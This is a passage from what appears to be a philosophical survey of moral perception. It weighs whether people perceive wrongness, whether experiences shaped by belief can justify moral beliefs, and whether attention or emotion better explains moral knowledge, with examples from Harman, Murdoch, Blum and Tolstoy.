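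Väyrynen also argues that his account covers more cases. We have moral responses to a photograph of a street child, to an imagined hit-and-run, and to a description of someone pushing a man off a footbridge. One general ability to move from non-moral information to a moral view would explain all of these, as well as our response to the burning cat. If we perceive badness in the burning of the cat, we need a further ability to explain the other responses. But we can also think about dogs that we imagine or read about, and this doesn't show that we never *see* that an animal is a dog. A better reason to prefer his account is that it relies on beliefs, habits of thought and emotions, which everybody already accepts.

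### What evidence could decide between them?

Both sides agree that we perceive many of the non-moral features that make acts wrong, that responding to these features morally takes training, and that moral responses affect what an overall experience is like. They also agree that Norma wouldn't notice any gap between seeing the fire and being appalled by it. So she can't settle the question by examining her own experience.

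One test is whether moral appearances persist when we stop believing them, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does. If burning a cat still struck someone as wrong after he became convinced that it was fine, this might suggest that he was perceiving something. Väyrynen discusses people who still feel disgust at affection between gay couples long after deciding that it isn't wrong. But both accounts can explain such cases, since both say that emotions help produce moral experiences, and emotions are often slow to follow beliefs. Some evidence also suggests that moral appearances are easier to change than visual ones. Many people who come to believe that eating meat is wrong start to see meals differently, though Väyrynen calls this evidence anecdotal.

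He finds more support in how people check their impressions. If you suspect that a barn is only a painted front, you take a closer look. If you suspect that an act only seems wrong, you usually imagine it from someone else's point of view or ask whether you have overlooked something relevant, which is how we would expect people to check a thought. We do sometimes look again in moral cases, for example to see whether a slap was really a playful pat, but then we are checking what happened, not whether a slap would be wrong.

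For this reason, and because there is no evidence that Norma's vision differs from Pathos's, Väyrynen's explanation is the better one for now. That could change if someone found a moral effect on vision that emotion and judgment couldn't explain.

### Seeing that something is bad

Werner's hidden villain creates another difficulty. If the villain will shoot the youths unless the cat burns, burning it may not be wrong. Yet Norma would see the same flames and hear the same screams, and Werner expects her experience still to differ from Pathos's. What is happening to the cat is bad even when it is necessary, so this difference is at most evidence that Norma perceives that *badness*, not that she perceives the wrongness of the act.

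Werner (2019), in *Which Moral Properties Are Eligible for Perceptual Awareness?*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He starts from Eli Chudnoff's example of a car parked beside a fire hydrant. You see how close together they are. You don't see that the car is illegally parked, at least not by sight alone, because that also depends on the law. If the city had never passed its parking rule, the car would have been legally parked and would have looked the same.

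Werner turns this into a test. You are not perceptually aware of a property if some fact outside your field of perception could have been different, so that the property was missing from the scene, and your experience would have been exactly the same. Greenness passes, because changing something out of sight can't remove the green from a scene without changing how the scene looks. The property of being in Chicago fails, even if you are looking at a street in Chicago. The test gives only a necessary condition, so we may still fail to perceive a property that passes it.

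Whether an act is wrong, all things considered, usually depends on facts that nobody on the scene can see, such as what would have happened otherwise. So wrongness probably fails the test. But if some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever the circumstances, their wrongness could pass, because nothing out of sight could make a difference. The badness of pain may depend only on the pain, so it can pass. A reason that counts against an act but might be outweighed by other reasons can also pass.

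If this is right, when Harman's onlooker thinks "That's wrong," she goes beyond anything she perceives. She might perceive that something terrible is happening to the cat and that there is a strong reason to stop it. To conclude that the youths are acting wrongly, she must also assume that they have no hidden justification. That assumption is almost certainly true, but she doesn't perceive that it is.

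### Rudeness, lies and whose turn it is

Some philosophers think we should look for moral perception among thick properties instead. Väyrynen quotes Jonathan Dancy, who says he can perceive the rudeness of a gesture, the caring nature of a response, and "its being her turn". Like cruelty, these are closer than wrongness to things everyone agrees we perceive, such as a sneer or an outstretched hand. Chappell holds that we directly experience both thick properties, such as cowardice and glory, and thin ones.

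But many thick properties also depend on what is out of view. In a card game, whose turn it is depends on who played last, which you won't have seen if you came into the room afterward. Audi thinks we can *hear* a lie, as when we see a man get change for a hundred-dollar bill and then hear him tell a friend who needs a small loan that he has no more cash. Someone who arrived after he got the change would hear the same words without hearing a lie. If Werner's test is sound, neither whose turn it is nor whether someone is lying is perceptible in such cases. Rudeness and cruelty are better candidates for perception when the things that make an act rude or cruel, such as a victim's tears and a tormentor's grin, are in view.

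Dancy could reply that a regular player who has followed the game sees whose turn it is without working it out. Chappell makes a similar point by comparing values with tax invoices. We need the right background to recognize an invoice, but we still encounter it directly rather than infer it from something more basic. This fairly describes what recognizing an invoice feels like, but Väyrynen's account predicts the same feeling, since he thinks a habitual transition in thought can seem as immediate as sight. And if words like "rude" only describe, as he suspects, someone could see that a gesture was rude without seeing anything evaluative.

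### Like shapes or like colors?

If moral properties do show up in experience, we can ask whether we perceive them as we perceive shapes or as we perceive colors. This resembles the question of whether wrongness is a secondary quality, but it concerns the experience rather than the property. Heather Logue distinguishes experiences whose character depends mostly on the property perceived, as may be true when we see a square's shape, from those whose character depends mostly on the perceiver, as may be true when we see red. In *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?*, Werner (2023) asks which kind experiences of moral properties would be.

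Werner's best argument for the shape-like answer is about authority. You can ignore the rules of etiquette if you don't care about etiquette, but morality seems to make demands on you whether you care or not, and people often describe moral experience as an experience of being under such a demand. If the moral property itself helps determine what the experience is like, then we could learn from the experience that morality has this authority. Werner gives less weight to the fact that moral perception seems to move people to act immediately, because there are other good explanations of that. He also finds no special reason to believe that we must be directly acquainted with moral properties to think about them.

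The main argument for the color-like answer is that moral perception probably depends on cognitive penetration. If Norma's upbringing and beliefs make the burning look bad to her, then she contributes more to the experience than the badness does. Werner finds this argument strongly suggestive. He replies that her beliefs might only help her detect the badness, which could then make her aware of its authority, but he admits that this reply may look ad hoc.

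People can also have illusory experiences of moral authority. Werner answers that a genuine perception can give us knowledge that an illusion can't, even if we can't tell the two apart. That may be true when illusions are rare, but strict parents can make a child feel that putting his elbows on the table is simply not done, whatever anybody wants. If people can have this feeling about table manners, which have no such authority, then having it about cruelty is weak evidence that morality has that authority.

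## Can an experience shaped by moral beliefs justify a moral belief?

A child who feels that putting his elbows on the table is simply not done, only because he believed his parents, shouldn't treat the feeling as new evidence that they were right. Similarly, if people do have experiences that present acts as wrong, but those experiences come from moral beliefs they already hold, citing the experiences in support of the beliefs looks circular.

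### Jill and the angry face

Siegel's *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification* (2011) gives the standard example of this kind of circle. Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry with her. When she meets him, her belief makes his face look angry to her, which she takes as confirmation. Siegel retells the story in *1. An epistemic puzzle*, on The Brains Blog, and adds that anyone else would see that Jack's expression is neutral. She compares the case to Jill telling Jack a rumor and Jack, having forgotten where he heard it, telling it back to her, which gives her little or no more reason to believe it. Siegel says that people in Jill's position think they are testing their beliefs against the world when they are only checking them against their own beliefs.

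The man raised to despise marriage between people of different races may be in Jill's position when he sees the couple kiss. Yet beliefs and training can also improve what people see, as they do for the radiologist. Siegel imagines a villain who once admired the grace of pickpockets and, because he has reformed, now sees a theft on the subway as wrong. She thinks he can know why the theft looks different to him and still be justified in believing what he sees. Other people can check what the radiologist and Jill think they see. It is harder to say why the villain's experience is better than that of the man who objects to the kiss, because the obvious answer, that theft is wrong and the couple's marriage isn't, is a moral judgment the man would dispute.

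The reasoning is also less circular in most moral cases than in Jill's. Jill ends up with the belief she started with. Harman's onlooker starts with a general belief, such as that tormenting animals for fun is wrong, and ends up believing that these particular youths are acting wrongly, which she could not have believed before she rounded the corner. She has learned something by looking, but perhaps only that the youths are tormenting a cat for fun, with her general belief supplying the rest. In that case her experience gives the general belief no further support, even if she already had good reason to hold it. Siegel describes a similar version of Jill's story, in which Jack has left an angry note. The note gives Jill good reason to think he is angry, but his face would look angry to her whatever his expression, so seeing it seems to give her no additional reason.

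### Justified by default

The philosopher James Pryor defended a view in 2000 on which Jill may be justified after all. The view is known as dogmatism because of its blunt response to skeptics. On this view, if an experience presents things to you as being a certain way, you are justified in believing that they are that way unless you have a reason for doubt. You don't first need to be justified in believing anything else, such as that your eyes are reliable. Philosophers call a reason for doubt that removes your justification a defeater. In a moral example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you see a father hug his child, and the hug looks good to you, so you are justified in believing that it is good. If you then learn that he has a criminal record for incest, you lose that justification.

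Robert Cowan gave the name "perceptual intuitionism" to the view that normal people have non-inferential justification for moral beliefs by having moral perceptual experiences (abstract on PhilPeople). Dogmatism is a natural foundation for this view. If the burning of the cat looks wrong to the onlooker and she has no defeater, she is justified in believing that it is wrong, without needing a moral principle or an argument that her moral experiences are accurate. Cowan (2012), in *Intuition, Perception and Emotion*, calls the general strategy "innocence by association" because it defends moral beliefs by claiming that we justify them in much the same way as other beliefs.

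Pryor thought that the influence of beliefs on experience was no threat to his view, dogmatism, because what an experience justifies is a separate question from where it comes from. The encyclopedia illustrates this with sunglasses. The lenses affect what you see, but your beliefs are justified by your experience, not by the sunglasses. When the article was written, nobody had used this defense of moral perception in print, although anyone who accepts dogmatism could use it.

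The analogy works for lenses that darken everything. If someone had painted a knife on the lenses, so that every stranger appeared to be armed, the wearer's experience would be much weaker evidence, at least once he found out. Pryor can agree, because finding out about the paint would give the wearer a defeater. Jill's case is harder because she may never find out. Siegel looks for a defeater that Jill must have, and considers several rules that might supply one:

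- Jill should distrust an experience that matches what she already believed. But you probably expect to find chairs in a classroom, and this doesn't prevent you from learning that they are there by looking.
- She should distrust an experience if she can tell that her beliefs produced it. But this rule would also condemn the reformed villain's experience, and it wouldn't apply to Jill if she had forgotten her earlier belief or had no idea that it affected her.

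A dogmatist might accept that Jill is justified and compare her to someone who sees a red cube because of a random jolt to the brain. This person has done nothing wrong in believing that there is a cube. Siegel replies that the influences on our experience often aren't like jolts. Vanity, for example, can make a performer see approval in the neutral faces of his audience, and we do blame people for vanity.

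Siegel concludes that Jill's experience gives her little or no justification to begin with. *Experience and Epistemic Structure* explains that, in Siegel's terms, the experience's source *downgrades* it rather than defeating it. In The Brains Blog's *2. (Ir)rational perception*, she mentions other explanations, including the view of Jack Lyons and others that the experience is defective because it is unreliable.

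Dogmatism has the uncomfortable consequence that the man who objects to the kiss is also justified, as long as he has no reason to distrust his reaction. This isn't absurd, since people with misleading evidence often have justified false beliefs. He may well have defeaters if he knows that other people see nothing wrong and that his parents trained him to react as he does. But the onlooker also knows that her parents trained her, so a skeptic will say she has the same defeater.

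### Beliefs at work and beliefs long past

Even if moral experiences justify beliefs, they may not provide the non-inferential justification that perceptual intuitionism requires. If an act looks wrong to you only because of your moral beliefs, your justification for believing that it is wrong seems to depend partly on your justification for those beliefs. Cowan finds this dependence plausible and doubts that moral perceptual experiences support intuitionism, even if people have them.

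Werner agrees about cases like Jill's, in which the belief affects the experience at the time. But he thinks beliefs can also retrain perception over the years and then play no further part. If people learn to see the Müller-Lyer illusion by growing up among square corners, for example, that learning is in the past. Someone who grew up this way and believes that one wall is longer than another can cite her visual experience as justification without explaining how her visual system developed, just as nobody has to describe the evolution of the eye before claiming to see a green cup. Werner suggests that moral experience might develop similarly. A child starts with good and bad feelings about what happens around him, and his moral beliefs gradually reshape his perception and emotions until he responds to certain acts without relying on those beliefs.

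Amir and Firestone's evidence counts against this explanation of the illusion, but Werner needs only that perception can sometimes develop this way, and he also cites research on perceptual expertise. He admits that we don't know how often moral experience is like this. One test would be whether the experience persists when the person believes it is inaccurate. If a coffee taster still tastes citrus when she is convinced there is none, her beliefs at the time are probably not producing the taste.

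The distinction between past and present influence answers the objection that moral experience depends on moral belief, but it doesn't remove the worry about circularity. Suppose Jill's lifelong suspicion of people has trained her visual system to see anger in neutral faces. She has now given up her suspicions, but the faces still look angry. Her experiences no longer depend on any belief, yet they are no better as evidence. Werner can reply that her visual system is unreliable, and that he requires a process to have whatever features are needed to justify beliefs. That seems right, but then a person's moral experiences justify her beliefs only if her upbringing trained her well.

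### Faraci's argument

Faraci, in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception*, grants that we may perceive wrongness and may even gain knowledge by doing so. He argues that perception still can't be the ultimate source of our moral knowledge:

1. If you perceive one thing by way of an experience of another, you gain knowledge in this way only if you have background knowledge of some relation between them. (Faraci calls this principle Mediation.)
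2. People perceive moral properties by way of experiences of non-moral ones.
3. So moral perception gives knowledge only to people who already know principles that connect the non-moral with the moral.
4. Perception can't be the source of all these principles.
5. So moral knowledge can't come from perception alone.

Faraci supports Mediation with an ordinary case. A bus cuts Vera off in traffic, and her companion sees that she is angry. Philosophers disagree about whether he literally sees her anger or sees only a scowl and judges that she is angry. But in either case, he must know something about how Vera's scowls relate to her moods. If he didn't know that scowls had anything to do with anger, he couldn't tell from her scowl that she was angry.

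Faraci supports the second step with cases in which something is faked. If Vera, a good actor, only pretended to be angry, her companion would still see her as angry, which suggests that he perceives anger by way of her behavior. Similarly, if the youths were using an animatronic cat and a hologram of fire, the onlooker would still see their act as wrong. Otherwise she would have to detect that the cat was fake by noticing the absence of wrongness, which Faraci thinks is incredible. This case avoids the problem with Sturgeon's test because it removes the wrongness without changing the onlooker's *experience* of the fire and the suffering.

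Faraci applies the same test to an example of McGrath's. Alice believes homosexuality is wrong because she accepts the authority of scripture. Then she gets to know Bob and Chuck, a couple who live next door, and gradually comes to believe that nothing is wrong with their relationship. According to McGrath, she doesn't infer this from any principle, since her principles imply the opposite. Faraci replies that if Bob and Chuck had been straight actors preparing for a play, Alice would have changed her mind in the same way. So her new belief depends on non-moral things she noticed about them. This seems right, but it doesn't show that she already knew a principle permitting such relationships. Faraci needs Mediation to reach that conclusion, and Alice's case is a reason to doubt Mediation, since she seems to have learned something that went against her principles.

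The fourth step resembles Crow's argument that the onlooker can't have learned a principle from moral perceptions that already depend on it. Faraci adds that it doesn't help to infer one principle from perceptions that depend on another. A person might see many cats tormented, perceive wrongness each time, and infer that tormenting cats is wrong, just as someone might learn that water is H2O by finding the same molecules in many samples under a powerful microscope. But according to Mediation, she could have known that those acts were wrong only by relying on another principle, perhaps that causing suffering is wrong. If she learned that principle from cases too, she relied on yet another, so she must eventually rely on a principle that she knows in some other way.

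### Chairs and buses

Werner replied in 2018 that Mediation is ambiguous. If it requires a perceiver to be able to state the background knowledge, then hardly anyone knows by sight that there is a chair in the room, because few people can state a theory of chairs. If it requires only that the visual system contain information that lets it reliably identify chairs from their shapes, people meet the requirement, but they could also meet it in ethics. The onlooker's mind might move reliably from cruelty to wrongness without her knowing any principle beforehand.

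Faraci gives a partial answer. He thinks seeing a bus may be the same experience as seeing certain shapes and colors, described differently. If so, we don't perceive the bus by way of anything else, and Mediation doesn't apply. He admits his argument would also fail in ethics if experiences of suffering were the same as experiences of wrongness. But he doubts they are, since Werner's character Pathos sees the cat suffer without experiencing wrongness.

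This answer works less well for pine trees. A novice and an expert can see the same needles, but only the expert sees a pine. If the expert's skill gives her knowledge even though she can't state what it relies on, then the demanding form of Mediation is false. Werner's reply succeeds to that extent, but it depends on whether the onlooker's skill is reliable, which raises again the question of how she acquired it.

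Faraci considers someone who learned the word "wrong" as a child, when adults pointed at certain acts and said, "That is wrong." She may never have learned a principle, but we can ask how the adults knew which acts were wrong, and how their own teachers knew. The first person to use the word "bus" could have pointed at one. Faraci thinks moral concepts couldn't have started this way, because someone can always experience an act's non-moral features without experiencing it as wrong. Werner could reply that early humans might have had feelings that responded reliably to badness before they had a word for it. That is possible, but we would need some reason to think those feelings were responding to badness and not only to pain.

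### Moral knowledge without an experience of wrongness

McGrath's later work suggests that we could have moral knowledge through perception even if wrongness never appears in perceptual content. As the encyclopedia reports her account, experience trains our perceptual system to detect morally relevant things, such as the whimper of a kicked dog. Non-moral observations like this change how likely a moral belief is to be true, and the belief is perceptually justified if the system reliably tracks the moral facts.

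This account doesn't depend on whether the rich or the thin view of experience is correct. It also fits the way people often reach moral conclusions. Someone who advises a friend to leave her partner usually draws on relationships he has seen or been in rather than on a general principle. McGrath thinks that much of our most basic moral evidence consists of judgments about particular cases. Väyrynen, by contrast, holds that we need background moral beliefs to get from what we perceive to a moral judgment.

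For McGrath, then, a person can have perceptual justification without knowing that her perceptual system is reliable. Faraci is suspicious of such views and cites Laurence BonJour's well-known example of Norman, who has reliable clairvoyant powers but no evidence that he has them. Many philosophers think Norman's beliefs aren't justified, although they are usually true. However, someone who hears the dog whimper is not much like Norman, because she can give a reason for thinking the kick was wrong, namely that it hurt the dog. The difficulty for McGrath is that in giving this reason, the hearer seems to rely on a connection between pain and wrongness, which is the kind of background knowledge that Faraci thinks she needs.

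*Making Moral Judgments on Adequate Grounds* (2025), a paper in the journal *Ratio*, offers a way to accept the explanation without the background knowledge. In its example, a man in a coffee shop snaps at his server. Evidence that he distressed her is at least some evidence that he acted wrongly. The paper argues that, under certain conditions, this evidence is also enough to justify, non-inferentially, the belief that he acted wrongly. Its subtitle describes this as a move from "transparent evidence" to justified moral belief. In general, evidence for the non-moral facts that make an act wrong can directly justify the belief that it is wrong.

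If this is correct, an ordinary view of the server's face is enough, and we don't need to see wrongness or have a special faculty of moral intuition. The paper also holds that moral facts are then explanatorily connected to moral observations, contrary to Harman. Killoren's Fork Model is one way to understand this connection, with the server's distress in place of the cat's agony.

The view also distinguishes the onlooker from the man who objects to the kiss. The suffering she sees makes the youths' act wrong, whereas the couple's races don't make anything wrong, so he has no evidence of a ground for his belief. He would deny this, and the view gives us no way to persuade him. A more serious problem concerns people who have the evidence but don't understand its significance. Suppose another customer sees that the server is upset but has never suspected that upsetting people matters morally.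 If he is justified in believing that the man acted wrongly, justification is very easy to get. If he isn't, because he has yet to learn that distress counts against an act, then Mediation seems to be true after all. The plausibility of the view therefore depends on what the "certain conditions" are, and on whether they can exclude this customer without requiring him to have a moral belief.

### Learning from things that never happened

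People also form moral beliefs about imaginary cases. Almost everyone who hears about the man in Room 306 judges that the doctor must not cut him up. Daniel Wodak argues that intuitionists can easily explain this, because we can have intuitions about imaginary cases as well as real ones. If we need intuition to explain our knowledge about Room 306, and intuition could also explain our knowledge that burning the cat is wrong, then moral perception seems unnecessary. Hutton, in *Moral Experience*, contrasts the perceptual view with one on which moral experiences are emotions. His example, according to the encyclopedia, is a reader whose emotional response to a book about the brutalities of slavery justifies her in believing that slavery is wrong, although she sees only words on a page. Hutton argues that emotion can explain both her belief and the beliefs we form about events we witness.

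Defenders of moral perception can reply that they claim only that perception justifies *some* moral beliefs, just as we can learn about dogs by seeing them as well as by reading about them. But the comparison is imperfect, because what we read about dogs ultimately comes from people who observed them, whereas nobody observed the doctor in Room 306.

McGrath's view gives a better reply in some cases. If you saw a father hug his child yesterday and someone describes a similar hug today, your judgment about the imaginary hug may depend on what you saw. The same may be true of the book about slavery, since most readers have seen people suffer and be humiliated. Someone who has moved a lot of furniture can often imagine whether a sofa will fit through a door, and she learned to do this by moving real sofas. Moral imagination might likewise use abilities that people first acquired by watching how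 others treat each other.

Room 306 is harder to explain in this way, because most people are very confident about it even though they have experienced nothing like it. A defender who appeals to intuition for such cases must explain why intuition doesn't also account for our judgments about real ones. According to the encyclopedia, an explanation of imaginary cases could easily make the perceptual explanation redundant. Simplicity isn't decisive, since people can have more than one way of knowing something. But the reply that only some moral knowledge is perceptual doesn't answer Faraci, who already accepts that some may be. He asks how anyone could see that an act was wrong without already knowing, in some other way, what makes acts wrong.

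## Is moral perception closer to attention or emotion than to sight?

Faraci's question assumes that moral perception would have to show us that an act is wrong. Several philosophers who write about moral perception have in mind something more like attention or emotion. When people say that a tactful host sees what is going on at her table, they mean that she notices things her guests miss, or that she responds to them with the right feelings, not that embarrassment or unkindness appears to her as a color does. If moral perception is like this, it may not matter that wrongness has no visible appearance. But we then need to ask what the host comes to know, because noticing that someone is unhappy isn't the same as knowing that anybody ought to help.

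### A mother-in-law, a kind friend and a passenger

*Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension* (Ratajczyk 2023) discusses an example from Iris Murdoch's *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). A woman, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar and tiresomely childish. M has perfect manners, so D never learns this. Later M admits to herself that she is conventional, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. She gradually comes to see D as "not vulgar but refreshingly simple", and as youthful rather than juvenile. Murdoch lets us suppose that D has emigrated or died by then, so that the whole change takes place in M's mind.

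Murdoch calls M's new way of seeing a just and loving gaze. She took the idea of attention from the French philosopher Simone Weil, who thought that to attend to someone properly we must empty ourselves and take in the other person as she is. Christopher Cordner points out that M needn't have noticed any new details about D. Clifton thinks M's attention is a moral achievement but doesn't reveal any moral property, while Silvia Panizza thinks both M's attention and the reality it reveals are moral. Ratajczyk thinks M uses her imagination to explore what one particular person is like, and that this is a better model of moral perception than detecting a property such as wrongness.

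If M learns anything, she learns more than a non-moral fact, since calling someone refreshingly simple is an evaluation. M also has a good reason to distrust her first opinion. Jealousy would have given her a low opinion of almost any daughter-in-law, so her opinion was poor evidence about D. M's doubt about her own judgment is the same kind that Harman raises about the onlooker's. Her second opinion is also open to doubt. She wants to be fair, and it is easier to be fond of someone who has died or moved abroad, so these facts might explain her new view whether or not D was delightful.

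Murdoch's example is a good answer to the objection that moral observation only confirms what the observer already believed, because M ends up rejecting what she believed. She may still be using standards she always had, if she always preferred simplicity to vulgarity. The objection that wrongness has no distinctive look doesn't apply, because the example doesn't require all refreshingly simple people to look alike. But the example doesn't answer the objection that moral facts aren't needed to explain moral judgments.

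In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell argues that seeing what kindness requires is enough to move a kind person to act. Suppose a kind man is about to leave for a party when a friend telephones in distress. On McDowell's view, the man sees that the situation requires him to stay and talk, and so he stays. McDowell thinks no set of rules could capture everything that kindness requires, so the man doesn't deduce this from a rule. On this view, he learns a moral fact, not only a fact about his friend's mood.

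Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, compare this ability to the expertise of bird-watchers. The comparison helps McDowell explain why people agree less about values than about colors, since most people can see colors but few are virtuous. But both sides of any moral disagreement can use this explanation, just as they can use McNaughton's talk of insensitive people.

McDowell can say that the kind man's judgment doesn't merely repeat a belief, since he had no rule for what to do that evening. He can also say that a requirement doesn't need a distinctive visual appearance, because the man has learned to recognize something other than a visual pattern. But McDowell thinks people acquire this ability by having their feelings trained, and Harman thinks such training explains moral judgments without any moral facts.

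In an example from Lawrence Blum, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train, and a woman in her thirties is standing nearby with two fairly full shopping bags. John is vaguely aware of her, but Joan is vividly aware that she is uncomfortable. Blum says that Joan perceives a morally relevant value that John does not.

The woman's discomfort is morally relevant, but it isn't a moral fact. A pickpocket might notice it as quickly as Joan did, and think only that the woman had no free hand to guard her purse. So Joan needs more than alertness to recognize that she ought to offer her seat. None of the four charges counts against her perceiving the discomfort. Discomfort shows in people's faces and posture, and affects our eyes through them. The woman's discomfort helps to explain why Joan thinks she is uncomfortable, and Joan didn't think so before she looked. But a skeptic about moral facts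 can accept all of this.

### Does attention find what matters?

Vance and Werner turn Blum's idea into a psychological theory. They distinguish it from the view that experience presents acts as wrong, which they consider too controversial. Their theory concerns what they call moral difference-makers, which are the features in view that make a moral difference in a situation. Someone's wince is often one. A traffic light's being red usually isn't, but it is if a driver has just gone through it and hit a pedestrian. The theory has two parts:

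- People's perceptual attention tends to respond to moral difference-makers.
- What people attend to influences their moral judgments and decisions, so changing what they attend to can change what they decide.

Vance and Werner think this explains three abilities of virtuous people. They notice morally relevant things that others overlook, recognize that a situation calls for moral thought before they apply any theory to it, and make fewer mistakes about things like whether someone is suffering. As evidence, Vance and Werner cite experiments on word recognition, vision and eye movements. In one, people's generosity under time pressure was influenced by whether they looked first at their own payoff or at a partner's.

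They don't say which properties are morally relevant, because they want their theory to be compatible with any account of what makes acts right or wrong. But this neutrality makes the first part hard to test. Experiments might show that people look at faces, but they can't show that faces matter morally, since a torturer also watches his victim's face.

Toribio (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, accepts that attention is important but argues that the evidence mainly reflects cognitive processes, such as memory, rather than perception. Vance and Werner cite a finding that people identify briefly flashed words such as "justice" and "evil" more often than non-moral words. Toribio replies that recognizing a word involves memory as well as vision. People who have just read "doctor" recognize "nurse" more quickly, because the first word makes related words easier to retrieve. Moral words are also related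 in meaning, so memory may explain the finding without vision being sensitive to morality. Similarly, the red light draws our attention to the driver's offense only because we have learned what red lights mean.

If background knowledge mostly determines what people attend to, the attentional theory may face a problem like the one Faraci raised for the view that we see wrongness. Vance and Werner have a partial answer, since they allow that people's moral judgments may train their attention over time. They need only claim that attention affects what people experience and decide, whatever guides that attention. Toribio grants this, so her objection is mostly about how much perception explains.

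Toribio also asks what directs attention, and adapts an answer from Jessie Munton's account of prejudice. Munton thinks that prejudice can consist in how easily different pieces of information come to mind. Someone who believes in equality may still think of terrorism as soon as he learns that a man is Muslim, and may then treat the man unfairly without noticing. Toribio calls such an ordering of information a salience structure, and suggests that a virtuous person's information is organized around moral categories such as right and wrong. She admits that we need a separate account of how our minds represent right and wrong. We would also have to make moral judgments to decide which salience structures are appropriate.

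On the attentional theory, wrongness need not look like anything or act on the senses, because we attend to winces and red lights. The theory also shows how people can learn something new by looking, as Joan does. However, it makes it more plausible that moral facts aren't needed to explain moral judgments. If attention to an animal's pain leads the onlooker to condemn the youths, then the pain, her attention and her moral outlook may explain her judgment without any appeal to wrongness.

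### Tolstoy at the guillotine

In *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* (2023), Hutton accepts that attention explains the three abilities but argues that it can't explain moral knowledge. One reason is that some morally relevant facts can't be seen. To know that a politician's innocent-sounding phrase is a coded racist appeal, you need to know its history. A deeper reason is that attention gives us only non-moral facts, and hardly any moral conclusions follow from these alone. So a person who noticed every relevant non-moral fact would still need some other way to become aware that an act was wrong.

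Hutton also argues that attention can't explain moral conversions, in which an experience leads someone to a moral belief that conflicts with their earlier beliefs. His example comes from Leo Tolstoy's *A Confession*. The young Tolstoy believed in an ethics of progress, which allowed capital punishment when it helped society advance. Then he saw an execution by guillotine in Paris. When he heard the head thump into the box, he understood "not just with my intellect but with my whole being" that no theory of progress could justify the execution.

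Tolstoy already knew that a guillotine cuts off heads and that a falling head makes a noise. If a friend had mentioned these facts in an argument about progress, Tolstoy would not have thought them a good objection. Hutton therefore argues that if Tolstoy had merely attended to these facts more closely, he should have gone on applying his old theory. Tolstoy must also have been in some state that presented the execution as wrong, and Hutton thinks this state was an emotion.

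The argument is strong but not conclusive. A person can know a fact, as smokers know the statistics on lung cancer, and still give it little weight until he sees what it means. Nicholas Sturgeon suggested a different explanation for a similar case, that the person unconsciously held moral beliefs that contradicted his theory. Tolstoy says that he learned to rely on the instincts of his own soul, which could mean that something in him had opposed executions all along. Hutton thinks it uncharitable to accuse everyone who changes his moral views of having contradicted himself beforehand. He can also reply that such an instinct is a tendency to feel something, not a belief.

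### What indignation and compassion present

Many philosophers think that indignation presents an act as wrong and compassion presents a person as needing help, much as fear presents a dog as dangerous. They call an emotion *fitting* when its object really is as the emotion presents it, so fear of a harmless dog is unfitting. This view descends from Hutcheson's theory of a moral sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism*, some of his successors take emotions to be the primary source of moral knowledge.

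Hutton begins the case for this view by varying examples such as Harman's. If the onlooker felt nothing when she saw the cat burn, like Werner's Pathos, we would have no reason to think that she did more than apply a learned rule. If she only read about it but felt horror, like Hutton's reader of the book about slavery, she would still seem to have a moral experience. So moral experience seems to occur with the emotion, whether or not she sees the event, and Hutton concludes that moral experiences are emotions. Someone who thinks that they are perceptions could say that the emotion causes a moral perception, but this extra state seems to have nothing left to explain.

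Emotions can also conflict with a person's moral beliefs, as fear of flying can persist in someone who believes that flying is safe. Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but feels too guilty to do it. Emotion can therefore explain Tolstoy's conversion when attention can't, because he gave up his theory when his horror conflicted with it.

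Hutton considers a possible counterexample, a teacher called Mr. Jaded who always recognizes rudeness but no longer feels anything about it. He suggests that Mr. Jaded may have emotions he can't detect, since people shown a picture of a spider too briefly to notice it can react as if afraid while reporting no fear. Hutton also suggests that Mr. Jaded may instead be reasoning from principles he can't put into words. This second suggestion is risky, because Sturgeon could also say that Tolstoy was reasoning from such principles. But unlike Tolstoy's judgments, Mr. Jaded's don't conflict with his earlier views.

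A more serious problem is that emotion explains bad conversions as well as good ones. Suppose a woman who has always opposed the death penalty serves on a jury, sees photographs of a murdered child, and comes away convinced that some people deserve to die. She already knew that some murderers kill children, just as Tolstoy knew what guillotines do. If he learned from his horror that executions are wrong, she seems to have learned from her outrage that some are right, yet at least one of them is mistaken. Hutton can say that only the fitting emotion gives knowledge, but to find out which emotion was fitting we would have to know whether anybody deserves to be executed.

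### Do emotions need reasons of their own?

It makes sense to ask someone her reason for being angry, but not her reason for seeing a cup. This suggests that moral justification can't start with emotions. *Sentimental perceptualism and the challenge from cognitive bases* (Milona and Naar, 2020) discusses the objection that emotions, unlike perceptions, depend on earlier mental states that represent their objects. You can't be angry about a remark unless you have heard it or heard of it. If your anger is reasonable only because you already have good reason to believe that the remark was wrong, it can't justify that belief.

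Hutton (2024), in *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, accepts that emotions need justification but denies that they need justified *moral* beliefs. He adapts an account by Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni, on which you need only two things for your outrage at a remark to be justified:

1. You have some non-moral information about the remark, such as what the speaker said and to whom.
2. Outrage is a fitting response to that information, because a remark with those features would be wrong.

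To meet the second condition, you need a tendency to respond in the right way. A good upbringing can give you this before you have any moral beliefs, and you don't have to know the principle that makes your response fitting. So the demand for reasons ends with non-moral information and a well-trained response to it.

This directly answers Faraci, who thinks we must already know principles connecting the non-moral with the moral. But Hutton's view implies that two people can feel equally certain, for what seem to them equally good reasons, when only one of them is justified. He imagines Katherine, who holds no moral principle against homosexuality but tends to feel hostile toward gay people. She sees two men kiss, is outraged, and concludes that they are acting wrongly. Hutton says her outrage doesn't justify her conclusion, because nothing about the kiss makes it wrong. He seems right, but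 Katherine would find no fault in her response if she examined it.

Hutton replies to the more general worry that people's emotions are often misleading. He thinks a person can form reliable beliefs from somewhat unreliable emotions if she watches for signs that an emotion is misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of her 100 moral emotions are fitting and 40 are not. She notices something suspicious about 36 of the unfitting ones, for example that she was tired or jealous, and ignores them. If she trusts the rest, she forms 64 beliefs, of which 60 (about 94 percent) are true. Hutton concludes that we must cultivate the skill of noticing such signs.

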